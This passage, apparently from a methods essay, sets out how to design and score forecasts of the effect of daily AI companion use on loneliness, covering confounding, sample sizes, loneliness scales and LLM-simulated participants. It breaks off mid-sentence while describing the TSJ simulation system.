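Causal effects are harder still. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at different prices. Real people bought less as prices rose, but the simulated shoppers' purchases first rose and then fell. Gui and Toubia also asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left open. When they raised only the current price in the prompt, the model also filled in higher prices for the last shopping trip and for rival products.

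The same could easily happen with companions. Given the prompt "she talks to an AI companion every night", a model may infer that she lives alone and has few friends, and therefore predict that she is lonely. Real companion users may well differ in those ways, so the inference may help the model predict the association between companion use and loneliness, but it would bias an estimate of the effect. A simple check is to ask the simulated person how lonely she was before she installed the app. If mentioning the companion in the prompt changes her answer, the model has also changed what she was like before she used it.

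### Confounding by prior loneliness

Real cohorts have a similar problem. Suppose that new daily users start out 6 points lonelier than the comparison group, that loneliness scores correlate at 0.7 over three years, and that companions have no effect. If both groups drift towards the same average, the expected gap after three years is 0.7 × 6, or 4.2 points. The initial difference alone could therefore produce the 4-point gap in the running example.

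Adjusting for loneliness at enrolment removes much of this, but a single questionnaire taken on a bad day is a noisy measure of how lonely someone usually is. Two measurements before the person starts using a companion would be better. Recruiting from an existing panel helps because the panel may have asked about loneliness for years before anyone installed a companion.

Target trial emulation helps with other errors in the comparison. In the method described in *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research*, researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who is eligible, what each group does, when follow-up begins and how they will analyse the outcome. They then reproduce each part as closely as possible with observational data. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* applied this method to eating habits, which, like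 companion use, people take up for their own reasons and may later abandon.

The exercise matters most for timing. In a trial, researchers check eligibility, assign people to groups and start follow-up at practically the same moment, called time zero. In an observational study, these steps can happen at different times. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75 per cent had at least one avoidable bias as a result. Studies of statins that grouped patients by how long they eventually took the drug suggested that it greatly reduced the risk of cancer, with an odds ratio for lung cancer of 0.23 among long-term users. When researchers instead compared people who started statins with people who did not, the hazard ratio for cancer was 1.02, or practically no effect.

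It is better to group people only by what they had done by time zero, and to keep them in that group even if they quit. Defining daily users as people who kept up the habit for all three years would be the equivalent mistake here, because those people probably found it helpful, or at least bearable. Researchers who want the effect of three years of unbroken daily use can drop people from the analysis when they stop and give more weight to similar people who continue. This estimates a different quantity and needs stronger assumptions about why people quit.

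Target trial emulation does not adjust for differences that nobody measured. If shy people are more likely to adopt companions and also become lonelier with age, researchers who don't measure shyness will wrongly attribute the added loneliness to the companions.

### What randomisation can add

Researchers could randomise part of the cohort. In an encouragement design, they offer a random half of the participants a free subscription, and nobody has to accept. In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned to analyse their French trial by assignment, comparing everyone asked to talk to an AI with everyone not asked. This comparison preserves the randomisation even when people ignore their instructions.

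An encouragement design would be expensive over three years. If the offer raised the share of people who use an AI companion daily by 20 percentage points, and daily use raised loneliness by 0.1 SD, the half of the cohort that received the offer would differ from the other half by only 0.02 SD. Detecting that difference would take about 39,000 people in each half.

Temporary abstention is more practical. Zhao and colleagues compared a two-week break with a one-day break, choosing one day rather than none for the control group partly to discourage participants from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Among those who finished, 81 per cent of the two-week group and 92 per cent of the one-day group complied fully. Repeating a two-week break each year, with a new random subsample of companion users, would show whether the short-term effect of stopping grows with years of use.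 It would not measure the total effect of those years, because two weeks may be too short to rebuild a friendship that lapsed years earlier.

Breaks from AI may also change later behaviour. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the group that took a two-week break still reported using AI less two weeks afterwards, although their ChatGPT logs did not confirm this. The researchers should therefore exclude anyone who takes part in an abstention experiment from the main three-year comparison, and should draw the subsample for the experiment before the cohort begins.

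Following up an experiment that has already finished is cheaper, but may show little. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* reached 114 of 149 participants a year later and found no lasting difference between the original groups after correcting for multiple tests. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

### Products that change

*Living with AI Companions* could not establish whether Character.AI changed its model or its moderation during the study. A three-year cohort will face many such changes, so its staff should keep a dated record, for every app participants use, of the model version (where the company discloses it) and of features such as memory, voice, romantic role-play and unprompted messages. They could also send a fixed set of test messages to the main apps each month and save the replies, which would catch some unannounced changes.

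Defining exposure by function makes the cohort more robust to participants switching apps. A companion user who moves from Replika to a general assistant for the same nightly conversation is still a companion user. Zhao and colleagues dealt with switching by blocking 36 web addresses of AI assistants, so participants could not easily move from ChatGPT to a rival. The purpose can also change while the app stays the same. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the Character.AI follow-up, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Researchers therefore have to ask about purpose again in each wave.

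Researchers should register rules for disruption along with the forecast. Participants stay in their original group throughout the study. Daily users remain in the daily-user group if their app closes, whether or not they find a replacement, and if the company removes romantic role-play or gives the chatbot a new personality. People in the comparison group remain there even if they start using a companion in 2029. These rules make the gap between the groups smaller and harder to interpret as an effect of continued use, but they prevent researchers from redrawing the groups after seeing the results. A forecast about one named product needs another rule, since it can't be sensibly scored if that product disappears in the first year. The simplest rule is to void the forecast if the product closes before a stated date.

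### How many people

For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. For a difference of 0.1 SD, *n* is 1,568.

Those 1,568 people have to answer the final survey, so if the cohort keeps only 37.1 per cent of its participants, as the Character.AI study did, it must enrol about 4,230 per group. Adjusting for loneliness at enrolment reduces the number needed, because initial loneliness explains part of the variation in final scores. If the correlation between first and last scores is *r*, researchers multiply *n* by 1 − *r*².

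| Correlation between first and last scores | Share retained | Needed at the end, per group | Enrolled, per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 37.1% | 1,568 | 4,230 |
| 0.7 | 37.1% | 800 | 2,160 |
| 0.5 | 37.1% | 1,176 | 3,170 |
| 0.7 | 76.5% | 800 | 1,050 |

The last row uses the retention rate from *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. Both retention rates cover only one year, and a three-year cohort could lose more participants. But nearly 60 per cent of the Character.AI study's original participants had become inactive on Prolific, the recruitment website, and the researchers had no other way to reach them. A cohort that collects phone numbers and a relative's address should keep more of its participants.

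Other problems increase the number of people the study must enroll. If one in five recorded daily users is misclassified and resembles the comparison group, a true difference of 0.10 SD would be measured as 0.08 SD, and the required sample would grow by more than half. Many new users will also never become daily users. If one in four does, finding 2,160 daily users means enrolling 8,640 new users. Recruiting four comparison participants for every daily user would reduce the number of daily users needed to about 1,350, with 5,390 comparison participants.

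Even at full size, the cohort would measure the gap only to within about 1.4 points either way on the 100-point scale, at 95 per cent confidence. It could distinguish a forecast of no gap from a forecast of 4 points, but would have little chance of distinguishing a forecast of 2 points from one of 3.

### The running example, fully specified

The target quantity below is an adjusted association, which researchers can observe directly in the cohort. If the forecast were of the causal effect, people would argue in 2030 about whether the analysis had isolated it.

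| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults aged 18 or over living in the United Kingdom, enrolled between January and June 2027, with no companion use in the 12 months before they started or, for the comparison group, before enrolment |
| Companion use | A conversation with any chatbot for friendship, emotional support or romance, whatever its brand |
| Daily users | People who enrol within 7 days of first use and then use a companion on at least 20 of the next 28 days, according to device logs and a questionnaire about purpose |
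| Comparison group | People with no companion use during the same 28 days, matched on age, sex, relationship status and loneliness at enrolment; other uses of AI allowed |
| Time zero | The end of the 28 days |
| Outcome | Loneliness score, rescaled from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning lonelier |
| Time | 36 months after time zero, give or take 30 days |
| Quantity | Average score of daily users minus average score of the comparison group, in points, among people still alive |
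| Analysis | Linear regression adjusting for loneliness at enrolment, age, sex, relationship status, living alone, recent bereavement or separation, and other AI use |
| Changes in use or product | Everyone stays in the group assigned at time zero, including people who quit, switch apps, start later or lose access |
| Missing answers | A method fixed at registration |
| Resolution | The first estimate from this analysis that the cohort team publishes, due by 31 December 2030; void if fewer than 400 people per group answer the final survey |

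The 28-day period is needed to identify daily users at time zero, but it leaves a little survivor bias because it excludes people who try a companion and quickly give it up. The analysis adjusts for loneliness at enrolment, so any change in loneliness during those 28 days still counts towards the gap.

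## Choosing outcome measures

The outcome in the running example has so far been a loneliness score from 0 to 100 that isn't based on any particular questionnaire. A forecaster has to choose a questionnaire before registering a forecast, because two reasonable measures of loneliness can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people.

In Folk and Dunn's study, chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation but no significant loss of social connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this difference to isolation being a changeable feeling, while social connection is closer to a stable self-image. If a cohort study found a gap of 4 points on isolation and 1 point on connection, a forecast of 4 points would be exactly right for isolation but off by 3 points for connection.

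The split may also be smaller than it looks, because one estimate can be significant and another not when the two are almost equal. A tiny difference could therefore decide whether a forecast of "a significant increase" is scored as right or wrong. Predicting the size of the gap is safer.

An outcome measure used to score forecasts in 2030 needs fixed wording, known reliability, enough sensitivity to detect real change, and a meaning that will stay the same as technology changes. These requirements can conflict. For example, people will answer questions about their settled self-image consistently, but their scores may hardly change in three years.

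### Loneliness scales

The UCLA Loneliness Scale is the obvious candidate. Its third version has 20 items, such as "I have nobody to talk to", which people rate from 1 (never) to 4 (always). There are also two short versions. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale* collects figures for their internal consistency, which is how closely a person's answers to the different items agree (1 is the maximum).

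| Version | Range of raw totals | Internal consistency | One raw point on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items | 20–80 | 0.89–0.94 | 1.7 |
| 8 items | 8–32 | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| 3 items | 3–9 | 0.72–0.87 | 16.7 |

The three-item version is popular in large surveys because it takes little time. Its scores correlate at 0.82 with those of the full scale, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*. Its scores are noisier, though. If the short version has a reliability of 0.72 and the full one 0.92, a cohort using the short version needs about 28 per cent more people to detect the same gap. Some researchers also reduce the three-item score to a yes or no. *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden during COVID-19 pandemic* counts anyone who scores 6 or more as lonely, so moving from 5 to 6 changes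 a person's category but moving from 6 to 9 does not. Forecasting the average score avoids this problem.

Internal consistency doesn't show whether scores hold steady over time. *Hikikomori in the Middle East* cites a correlation of 0.71 between two sittings of the 20-item scale in a sample of older people. The correlation is below 1 partly because of noise and probably partly because people really changed. Zhao and colleagues found a difference in loneliness within two weeks using a UCLA measure, which suggests the measure is sensitive enough for a three-year study.

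A single question takes even less time to answer. The Character.AI study included "I feel lonely", rated from 1 to 7, and the answers in the first survey had a standard deviation of 1.87. That is 31 points on the 100-point scale, compared with the 20 points assumed earlier, so detecting a 4-point gap would take well over twice as many people. One advantage of a single question here is that it can ask specifically about other people. Folk and Dunn, according to Hedrih, asked how isolated people had felt *from other people*, so a respondent had no reason to count a chatbot.

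### Well-being and time with people

The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving is a long questionnaire about many aspects of well-being. *Living with AI Companions* averaged six of its items, which covered life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support. Their internal consistency was 0.88 in the first survey and 0.89 in the second.

A high figure like this can hide differences between the items. Average belonging fell from 4.50 to 3.82 between the surveys, partly because people with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return. The item on bad feelings hardly moved (4.57 to 4.54, scored so that higher is better). A simulator that predicted a large rise in bad feelings and no loss of belonging could still get the average right. The choice of outcome also matters in the student texting experiment. UBC News notes that the chatbot appeared to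 ease negative mood, so it would count as helpful if the forecast was about mood but useless if it was about loneliness.

Outcomes also change at different speeds. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks felt no more competent or autonomous than the control group at the end of the break. Two weeks later they scored 0.18 SD higher on both.

Time spent with others in person may be the most sensitive candidate outcome. In the same trial, the frequency of in-person interactions rose by 0.18 SD, while loneliness fell by 0.10 SD. Technology is also fairly unlikely to change what this measure means, because a chatbot cannot be in the room as another person.

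The usual way of asking how long people spend with others is crude, however. The Character.AI researchers offered six bands, from "less than 10 minutes" a day to "more than 3 hours", so someone who goes from seven hours a day to four stays in the top band. Zhao and colleagues also sent short daily surveys asking how many people participants had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. Daily surveys rely less on memory and could record the time in minutes.

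Audio recorders don't rely on participants' memory. The Association for Psychological Science describes Valeria Pfeifer's analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried a device that captured short samples of sound. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year, a total drop of 28 per cent. A forecast of how much companion users will speak in 2030 would have to account for this decline, but a forecast of the difference between two groups would not if the decline affects both groups equally. However, someone who talks to a voice companion every evening will appear talkative in the recordings unless the researchers can separate that speech from the rest.

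### Emotional dependence

Several new questionnaires measure how much people depend on a chatbot emotionally, but a high score is not always bad. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) includes "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" among its items on relationship dependency, so a companion that relieved loneliness would raise its users' dependency scores. A forecaster who predicted harm in the form of higher dependency would then be scored as correct because of a benefit.

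*Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) measures the relationship itself, including whether people find it valuable for its own sake. This is useful for describing users, but it doesn't show how the relationship affects them.

Items about distress come closer to measuring harm. *How AI Companionship Develops* defines withdrawal as the unpleasant feelings that occur when someone stops or suddenly reduces an activity. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) has an item about feeling sad and anxious for fear of losing the emotional connection with the AI. But if an item's wording is so extreme that nearly everyone gives the lowest answer, it can't show a decrease and will miss small increases. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) gave young adults, few of whom used chatbots for companionship, an item about being unable to bear losing access, and the typical answer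 was 1 out of 5. Milder items leave more room to measure change. For example, the Character.AI users' agreement that they would be sorry to lose their chatbots averaged 4.97 out of 7.

Forecasters should avoid predicting rates of "addiction", because there is no agreed definition and people would argue over whether the forecast had come true. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that the evidence does not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

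### Health registers and phone logs

Official records, such as prescription data, are a poor match for loneliness, although they need no questionnaire and follow people who stop answering surveys. Suppose that 10 per cent of the comparison group start taking antidepressants within three years. With 800 people in each group, the cohort could reliably detect a rise only if the figure among daily users reached about 14 per cent. Even a rise that large would be hard to interpret, because a companion might make people depressed or might prompt people who were already depressed to see a doctor. People might also use a companion instead of seeing a doctor, in which case prescriptions would fall while they got worse.

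Call counts from phone logs were once a fair measure of contact with friends, but much of that contact has moved to messaging apps. Registers and phone logs are worth collecting as background, but neither is a good main outcome.

### When a question changes its meaning

Measurement invariance means that equally lonely people give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to and whatever year it is. Psychologists often model the answer to an item as

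answer = *a* + *b* × loneliness + error

where *b* is how steeply answers rise with loneliness and *a* is the answer expected at zero. To compare averages fairly, both *a* and *b* have to be the same in the two groups.

Using an AI companion could change how people answer loneliness questions without changing how lonely they are. One item on the UCLA Loneliness Scale is "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Suppose that daily users count their chatbot as company and answer half a step lower than equally lonely people in the comparison group. On the three-item version, that alone lowers their score by 8.3 points out of 100, so if they were really 4 points lonelier, they would appear about 4 points less lonely. On the 20-item version, this shift lowers the score by only 0.8 points, but a similar shift on five items would hide the 4-point gap.

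This is a strong reason to use the full scale. The full scale also lets researchers test for the problem with factor analysis, which estimates *a* and *b* for each item in each group. They can't do this with a single question. The test assumes that some items have kept their meaning. With little extra effort, researchers can also ask people, after they finish the scale, whether they were counting chatbots when they answered.

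Response shift is a similar change within one person. After three years with a companion that answers at once and never needs anything back, a user may expect more of friends. *Living with AI Companions* raises this possibility, suggesting that ordinary give and take may come to feel like an effort. The user could then report less support even though their friends behave as before. This is arguably a harm, but a different one from losing friends, and distinguishing the two requires a measure of behaviour, such as time spent with friends in person.

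Ratings of a chatbot can change within weeks. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, people's opinions of a generic study chatbot began to converge on their opinions of their own companion by the third week. They may have formed a similar bond with the study chatbot or started to judge it by habit.

Researchers can check for response shift by describing the same fictional person at every wave and asking participants how lonely he is. He might be a man who sees his sister once a week and talks to a chatbot most evenings. If daily users rate him as less lonely each year and the comparison group does not, the users' standards have probably changed. Researchers can also ask people to recall how lonely they were three years ago, but those answers are hard to trust because memory is unreliable.

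Researchers themselves can also make answers from different years incomparable by changing a question, as the Character.AI team did when they replaced a single choice of purpose with separate ratings. Someone who used a chatbot mostly for fun and a little for company would have ticked "entertainment" in 2025 and might have given companionship a middling rating in 2026. They would then look like a new companion user although their use hadn't changed. The companionship category was also too broad. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) explains that it covered both treating chatbots as a humanlike social contact and using them to strengthen contact with other people, which could have opposite effects on loneliness.

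The researchers had a partial remedy, because in both surveys they asked people to describe the relationship in a few keywords. A language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the answers and matched human coders on all four categories for 85 per cent of a sample of 30. A cohort that relies on this method should keep the original answers and sort every wave again with one model at the end, because differences caused by switching models could be mistaken for changes in people.

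Studies can number the same answers differently. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* codes the number of chatbots a person feels able to confide in from 1 to 6, with an average of 2.89. *Living with AI Companions* codes the same answers from 0 to 5, and its first-survey average is 1.87. A forecaster who missed the difference in coding would mistake it for a drop of about one point.

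If the wording of a measure has to change, researchers can give a random half of the cohort the old version and the other half the new one for a single wave, then use the difference between the groups' average scores to convert scores between versions.

### People's own verdicts

Loneliness scores leave out whether people are glad they had the relationship. There are three ways to ask, and the answers can differ:

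- In retrospect, are you glad you started?
- Knowing what you know now, would you start again?
- Before starting, would you have agreed to the way things turned out?

A woman whose companion helped her through a divorce may be glad she had it and still not want another companion. Researchers also need to ask about prior agreement at enrolment, because people can't reliably reconstruct in 2030 what they would have accepted in 2027. They could show people several short descriptions of life three years on, such as "you talk to the companion for an hour a day and see friends less often", and ask which they would accept. At the end of the study, they would find the description closest to what happened to each person and check whether that person had accepted it. Daily users will already have had a few days with the companion at enrolment, so the comparison group should answer too.

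Most existing questions measure attachment. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* found that some of 1,000 companion users would be unhappy to lose access to their bots. But people can miss something they don't approve of. In the second Character.AI survey, respondents' average agreement that they would be sorry to lose the chatbots was 4.46 out of 7, but their average agreement that they were proud to tell people about using them was only 2.84. Embarrassment may explain some of that difference.

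People's own judgments of how a chatbot affected them are also a poor guide to its measured effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, but people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their social lives. Endorsement therefore needs its own forecast and can't replace a loneliness score.

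Cohort studies should ask everyone who started using an AI companion, including those who quit, whether they would start again. If 80 per cent of continuing users would start again but only 30 per cent of those who quit would, and a quarter of the whole group has quit, the figure for everyone who started is about 68 per cent.

### When well-being and endorsement diverge

Suppose that after three years the daily users are 6 points lonelier than the comparison group, yet 75 per cent of them would choose to start using the companion again. They may believe, perhaps rightly, that they would have been even lonelier without it. They may value it for something else, such as role-play or comfort at night. Or their preferences may have adapted, since people who see less of their friends may come to care less about them.

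An adaptive preference is philosophers' term for a want that people form to fit their circumstances. Users with such preferences may be content despite having lost something. But marriages and friendships also change what people want, so the companion's influence alone is no reason to discard users' own assessments. There is more reason to doubt those assessments if the company designed the product to make leaving feel painful.

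Researchers can compare users' final verdict with what they accepted at enrolment, with the verdicts of those who quit, and with what users say at the end of a two-week break. If only 30 per cent had accepted this outcome beforehand and approval falls during the break, adaptation is a likely explanation. If approval stays near 75 per cent throughout, it is hard to dismiss. None of these comparisons is neutral, because people predict their own future values badly, quitters tend to be those the companion suited least, and someone two weeks into a break may simply miss it.

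Combining loneliness and endorsement into one score would be a mistake, because someone would have to decide how many points of loneliness one satisfied user is worth. Separate forecasts can show that a simulator is right about one outcome and wrong about the other, and they let readers apply their own weights.

### The smallest difference that matters

A cohort with thousands of participants can detect trivially small differences, so a forecaster should state in advance how large a difference would matter. For loneliness, 4 points out of 100 is a reasonable threshold. It equals 0.2 SD, which researchers conventionally call a small effect, and corresponds to answering two or three items on the 20-item scale one step higher. By this standard, the 1 to 3 points that the short experiments suggest would not matter much to the average user, although they might across millions of people.

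Convention is a weak basis for a threshold. Researchers running the cohort study could instead ask participants at 12 months whether they feel lonelier than a year ago, and calculate the average change in score among those who answer "a little". That average could replace the 4 points, as long as the forecaster registers the replacement rule at the start.

An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. If one user in ten becomes 40 points lonelier and nobody else changes, the average rises by the same 4 points. A separate forecast should cover individual changes that are too large to be explained by measurement error. With a reliability of 0.92 and an SD of 20 points, one person's score must change by about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The three-item version has a reliability of 0.72, which raises that threshold to about 29 points.

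### A short outcome set

Loneliness is the main outcome below. The thresholds are proposals, and all of the outcomes refer to the 36-month wave.

| Outcome | Smallest difference that matters | Resolution rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, on the 20-item UCLA scale | 4 points out of 100 between the groups | Subtract 20 from the raw total, divide by 60 and multiply by 100; use the adjusted gap; void if any item changes without a wave that compares old and new wording |
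| Large rise in loneliness | 5 percentage points between the groups | Share of each group whose score has risen by 20 points or more since enrolment |
| Well-being, on the six items from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | 0.25 points on the seven-point scale between the groups | Reverse the items on loneliness and bad feelings, average all six and use the adjusted gap |
| Time with people in person | 15 minutes a day between the groups, or about 90 hours a year | Average of seven daily reports in minutes; calls, messages and chatbots don't count |
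| Distress without the chatbot: "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | 10 percentage points since the 3-month wave | Share of the daily-user group choosing either of the top two of four answers; people who have quit count as "no" |
| Would start again | 10 percentage points from the forecast share | Share of the whole daily-user group, including people who have quit, answering "yes"; "unsure" does not count as "yes" |

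## Producing forecasts with simulated users

After choosing a target quantity and an outcome measure, a forecaster needs an estimate with a probability distribution around it. A language model can supply these in three ways. It can estimate the target quantity directly, fill in questionnaires in place of each participant, or act out months or years of conversation with a companion. These methods are listed from most to least supported by evidence.

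### Asking for the number

For a direct forecast, the researcher gives the model the cohort's protocol and a fully specified question: what will the adjusted difference in loneliness between daily users and the comparison group be at 36 months, in points out of 100? The researcher asks for a mean and several quantiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The prompt should include the planned sample size and specify that the forecast is for the estimate the cohort team will publish, so that the distribution covers sampling error as well as uncertainty about the true difference. The model has no web access.

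In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested this method on studies with registered plans whose results first appeared in 2026, after each model's stated knowledge cutoff. Her search produced 3,068 forecasting targets from 39 papers. She then removed targets where the published result didn't answer the registered question and made a few other exclusions, which left 1,459 targets from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on papers released from May onwards, which left 862 forecasts from 21 papers.

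Astra's median error was 0.053 SD and its average error was 0.098 SD. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The 80 per cent intervals were about right for five of the six models, containing between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of results. Only GPT-5.1, the oldest, was clearly overconfident, with 65.3 per cent of results inside its intervals. Forecasts with wider intervals tended to have larger errors.

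These results are impressive, but they may not be accurate enough to forecast the effects of companions. An average error of 0.098 SD is about 2 points on the 100-point loneliness scale, and the experiments on AI users suggest an effect of only 1 to 3 points. The effects reported in Vivalt's studies were typically larger, around 0.2 SD, since predicting zero gave a squared error of 0.040. Nearly all of those studies were also randomised, whereas the gap in the running example depends partly on who chooses to use a companion. A few papers with hard-to-predict results accounted for much of the total error, and the first three-year study of a new technology could easily be another such paper.

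One practical lesson is to write a detailed protocol, because studies with fuller descriptions tended to be easier to forecast. Those studies may also have differed in other ways.

The choice of model matters too. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, about the same as the pooled forecasts of 119 experts, while GPT-3.5's correlated at 0.07.

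### Building a twin of each participant

The second method produces a simulated version of the whole cohort:

1. Collect each participant's answers at enrolment, plus any earlier answers if they come from an existing panel.
2. Put those answers in a prompt, along with the person's companion use during the first 28 days.
3. Ask the model to answer the 20 loneliness items as that person would at 3, 12 and 36 months.
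4. Repeat this several times for each person, since the answers vary from run to run.
5. Run the registered regression on the simulated answers exactly as if they were real.

Ashokkumar and colleagues used a looser version of this method in their tests on survey experiments. They gave GPT-4 an invented person's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and outlook instead of a real participant's answers. The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. The predictions were also less accurate on a second archive, which contained 606 effects from 15 megastudies, studies that test many interventions at once.

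Forecasts about subgroups are riskier still, because they involve interactions, such as whether companions do more harm to people who live alone. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to a cohort forecast in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households. They built digital twins of panel members from their background details and answers before 2023, then used the twins to predict the same people's later answers. On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT 5.4 picked the exact answer 47.8 per cent of the time with no information about the person, and 53.1 per cent of the time with a profile and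 the most relevant past answers. The best of the three models tested reached 53.6 per cent.

The twins reproduced the overall spread of answers to each question better than they predicted individuals' answers. They did worse on social integration, leisure and personality than on stable matters such as household and religion, and loneliness is much more like the topics they did worse on. But Jia and colleagues used one-off surveys to predict the regular questionnaires, or the reverse, so the twins had no earlier answer to the same question. In a cohort, every twin would start with the person's own loneliness score.

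Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of a long-running German panel and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best version was 78.8 per cent accurate, and the highest correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.59. Giving the model the raw history of questions and answers worked better than giving it a written summary of the person, at least when the model had all the available information.

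An accuracy of 78.8 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83 per cent. Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe an earlier evaluation of 164 outcomes in which random answers scored 62.9 per cent. Twins given a full personal history, including hundreds of survey answers, scored 74.8 per cent, barely more than the 74.6 per cent scored by twins given only 14 demographic facts. More recently, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* on another study in which twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

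Simulated users may fail to reflect the passage of time, which is a more worrying problem for a three-year forecast. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins of people in COVID-Dynamic, a 16-wave panel study from the pandemic. When the twins answered questions from the tenth wave, most models were 75 to 80 per cent accurate. Adding the date, the state of the pandemic or the recent news to the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy, even though the models usually recognised the date. One model's accuracy stayed between 76.5 and 77.0 per cent whatever the prompt said about time. A twin of a companion user might therefore give much the same answers for month 3 and month 36, and the forecaster would be presenting a short-term prediction as a long-term one.

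### How predictable are individual lives?

Some of these failures may have little to do with language models. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for more than 4,000 American families when the child was 15, using about 13,000 variables on each family collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best models explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5 per cent for the other outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. The best machine learning models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four predictors.

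Language models have since added some background knowledge, but how much depends on the outcome being predicted. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) used a long-running American household survey to estimate how many real observations a conventional model would need to predict as well as a language model. A typical prompt described a 37-year-old married man in Tennessee, including his job, schooling, health and religion, and the language model predicted whether he owned or rented his home. It predicted home ownership about as well as a conventional model trained on 600 observations. For hourly wages, the equivalent was about 20 observations. Gao and colleagues predicted people's circumstances from other facts in the same survey, which should be easier than predicting them years ahead.

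A forecast of a group average can be accurate even when the individual predictions are poor. If each of 800 twins per group is wrong by 20 points in a random direction, the predicted gap between the group averages will typically be off by only 1 point. But errors that the twins share, such as the assumption that nightly users must be lonely, do not cancel, and adding more twins will only make the forecaster more confident in a wrong forecast.

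### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Checking whether simulated people give realistic answers reveals very little about whether the simulator predicts effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour in 62 countries. They compared three language models with ordinary regressions fitted to human data.

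| | Average error in a person's score | Average error in a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The language models were nearly as good as the regressions at predicting people's scores, but their errors in predicting effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

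Li and Ji gave three models examples of similar real respondents. This prompt produced the smallest errors in individual scores for all three models, but it increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error in the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which had the models reason from a psychological theory, reduced the treatment effect error in eight of nine combinations, but a researcher choosing the prompt with the most realistic individual responses wouldn't reliably have picked it.

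Part of the problem was that the simulated people were too consistent. Belief in climate change correlated with taking action at just 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 among simulated ones and 0.75 when the simulation used the theory-based prompt. A companion simulator could similarly exaggerate the link between feeling close to a chatbot and neglecting friends.

Li and Ji used small models that are now old, and stronger ones may do better. But the problem will remain, because an effect is a small difference between two averages, and a simulator can get both averages roughly right but the difference badly wrong. A forecaster should therefore choose between prompts by testing them on effects that have already been measured but whose results the model hasn't seen.

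### Acting out the relationship

Neither direct questioning nor twins represent what happens between the user and the companion. The third method does, by having one language model play the user and another play the companion. The most developed example is TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), the system behind the 30-day simulations that Shen and colleagues published in June 2026. Each simulated day goes roughly as follows:

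1. One model writes three possible scenes that continue the story so far. Some templates describe everyday life, and others are there to bring out a particular risk.
2. The system picks a scene. Half the time it weighs the user's emotional pull towards each scene against their restraint, and half the time it chooses more or less at random.
3. Another model turns the user's psychological state into an inner monologue. The state is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for traits such as separation anxiety.
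4. A model playing the user reads the monologue and up to three relevant memories, then talks to the companion for at most seven turns.
5. The system condenses the conversation into a factual memory and updates the psychological state.

The update rule is

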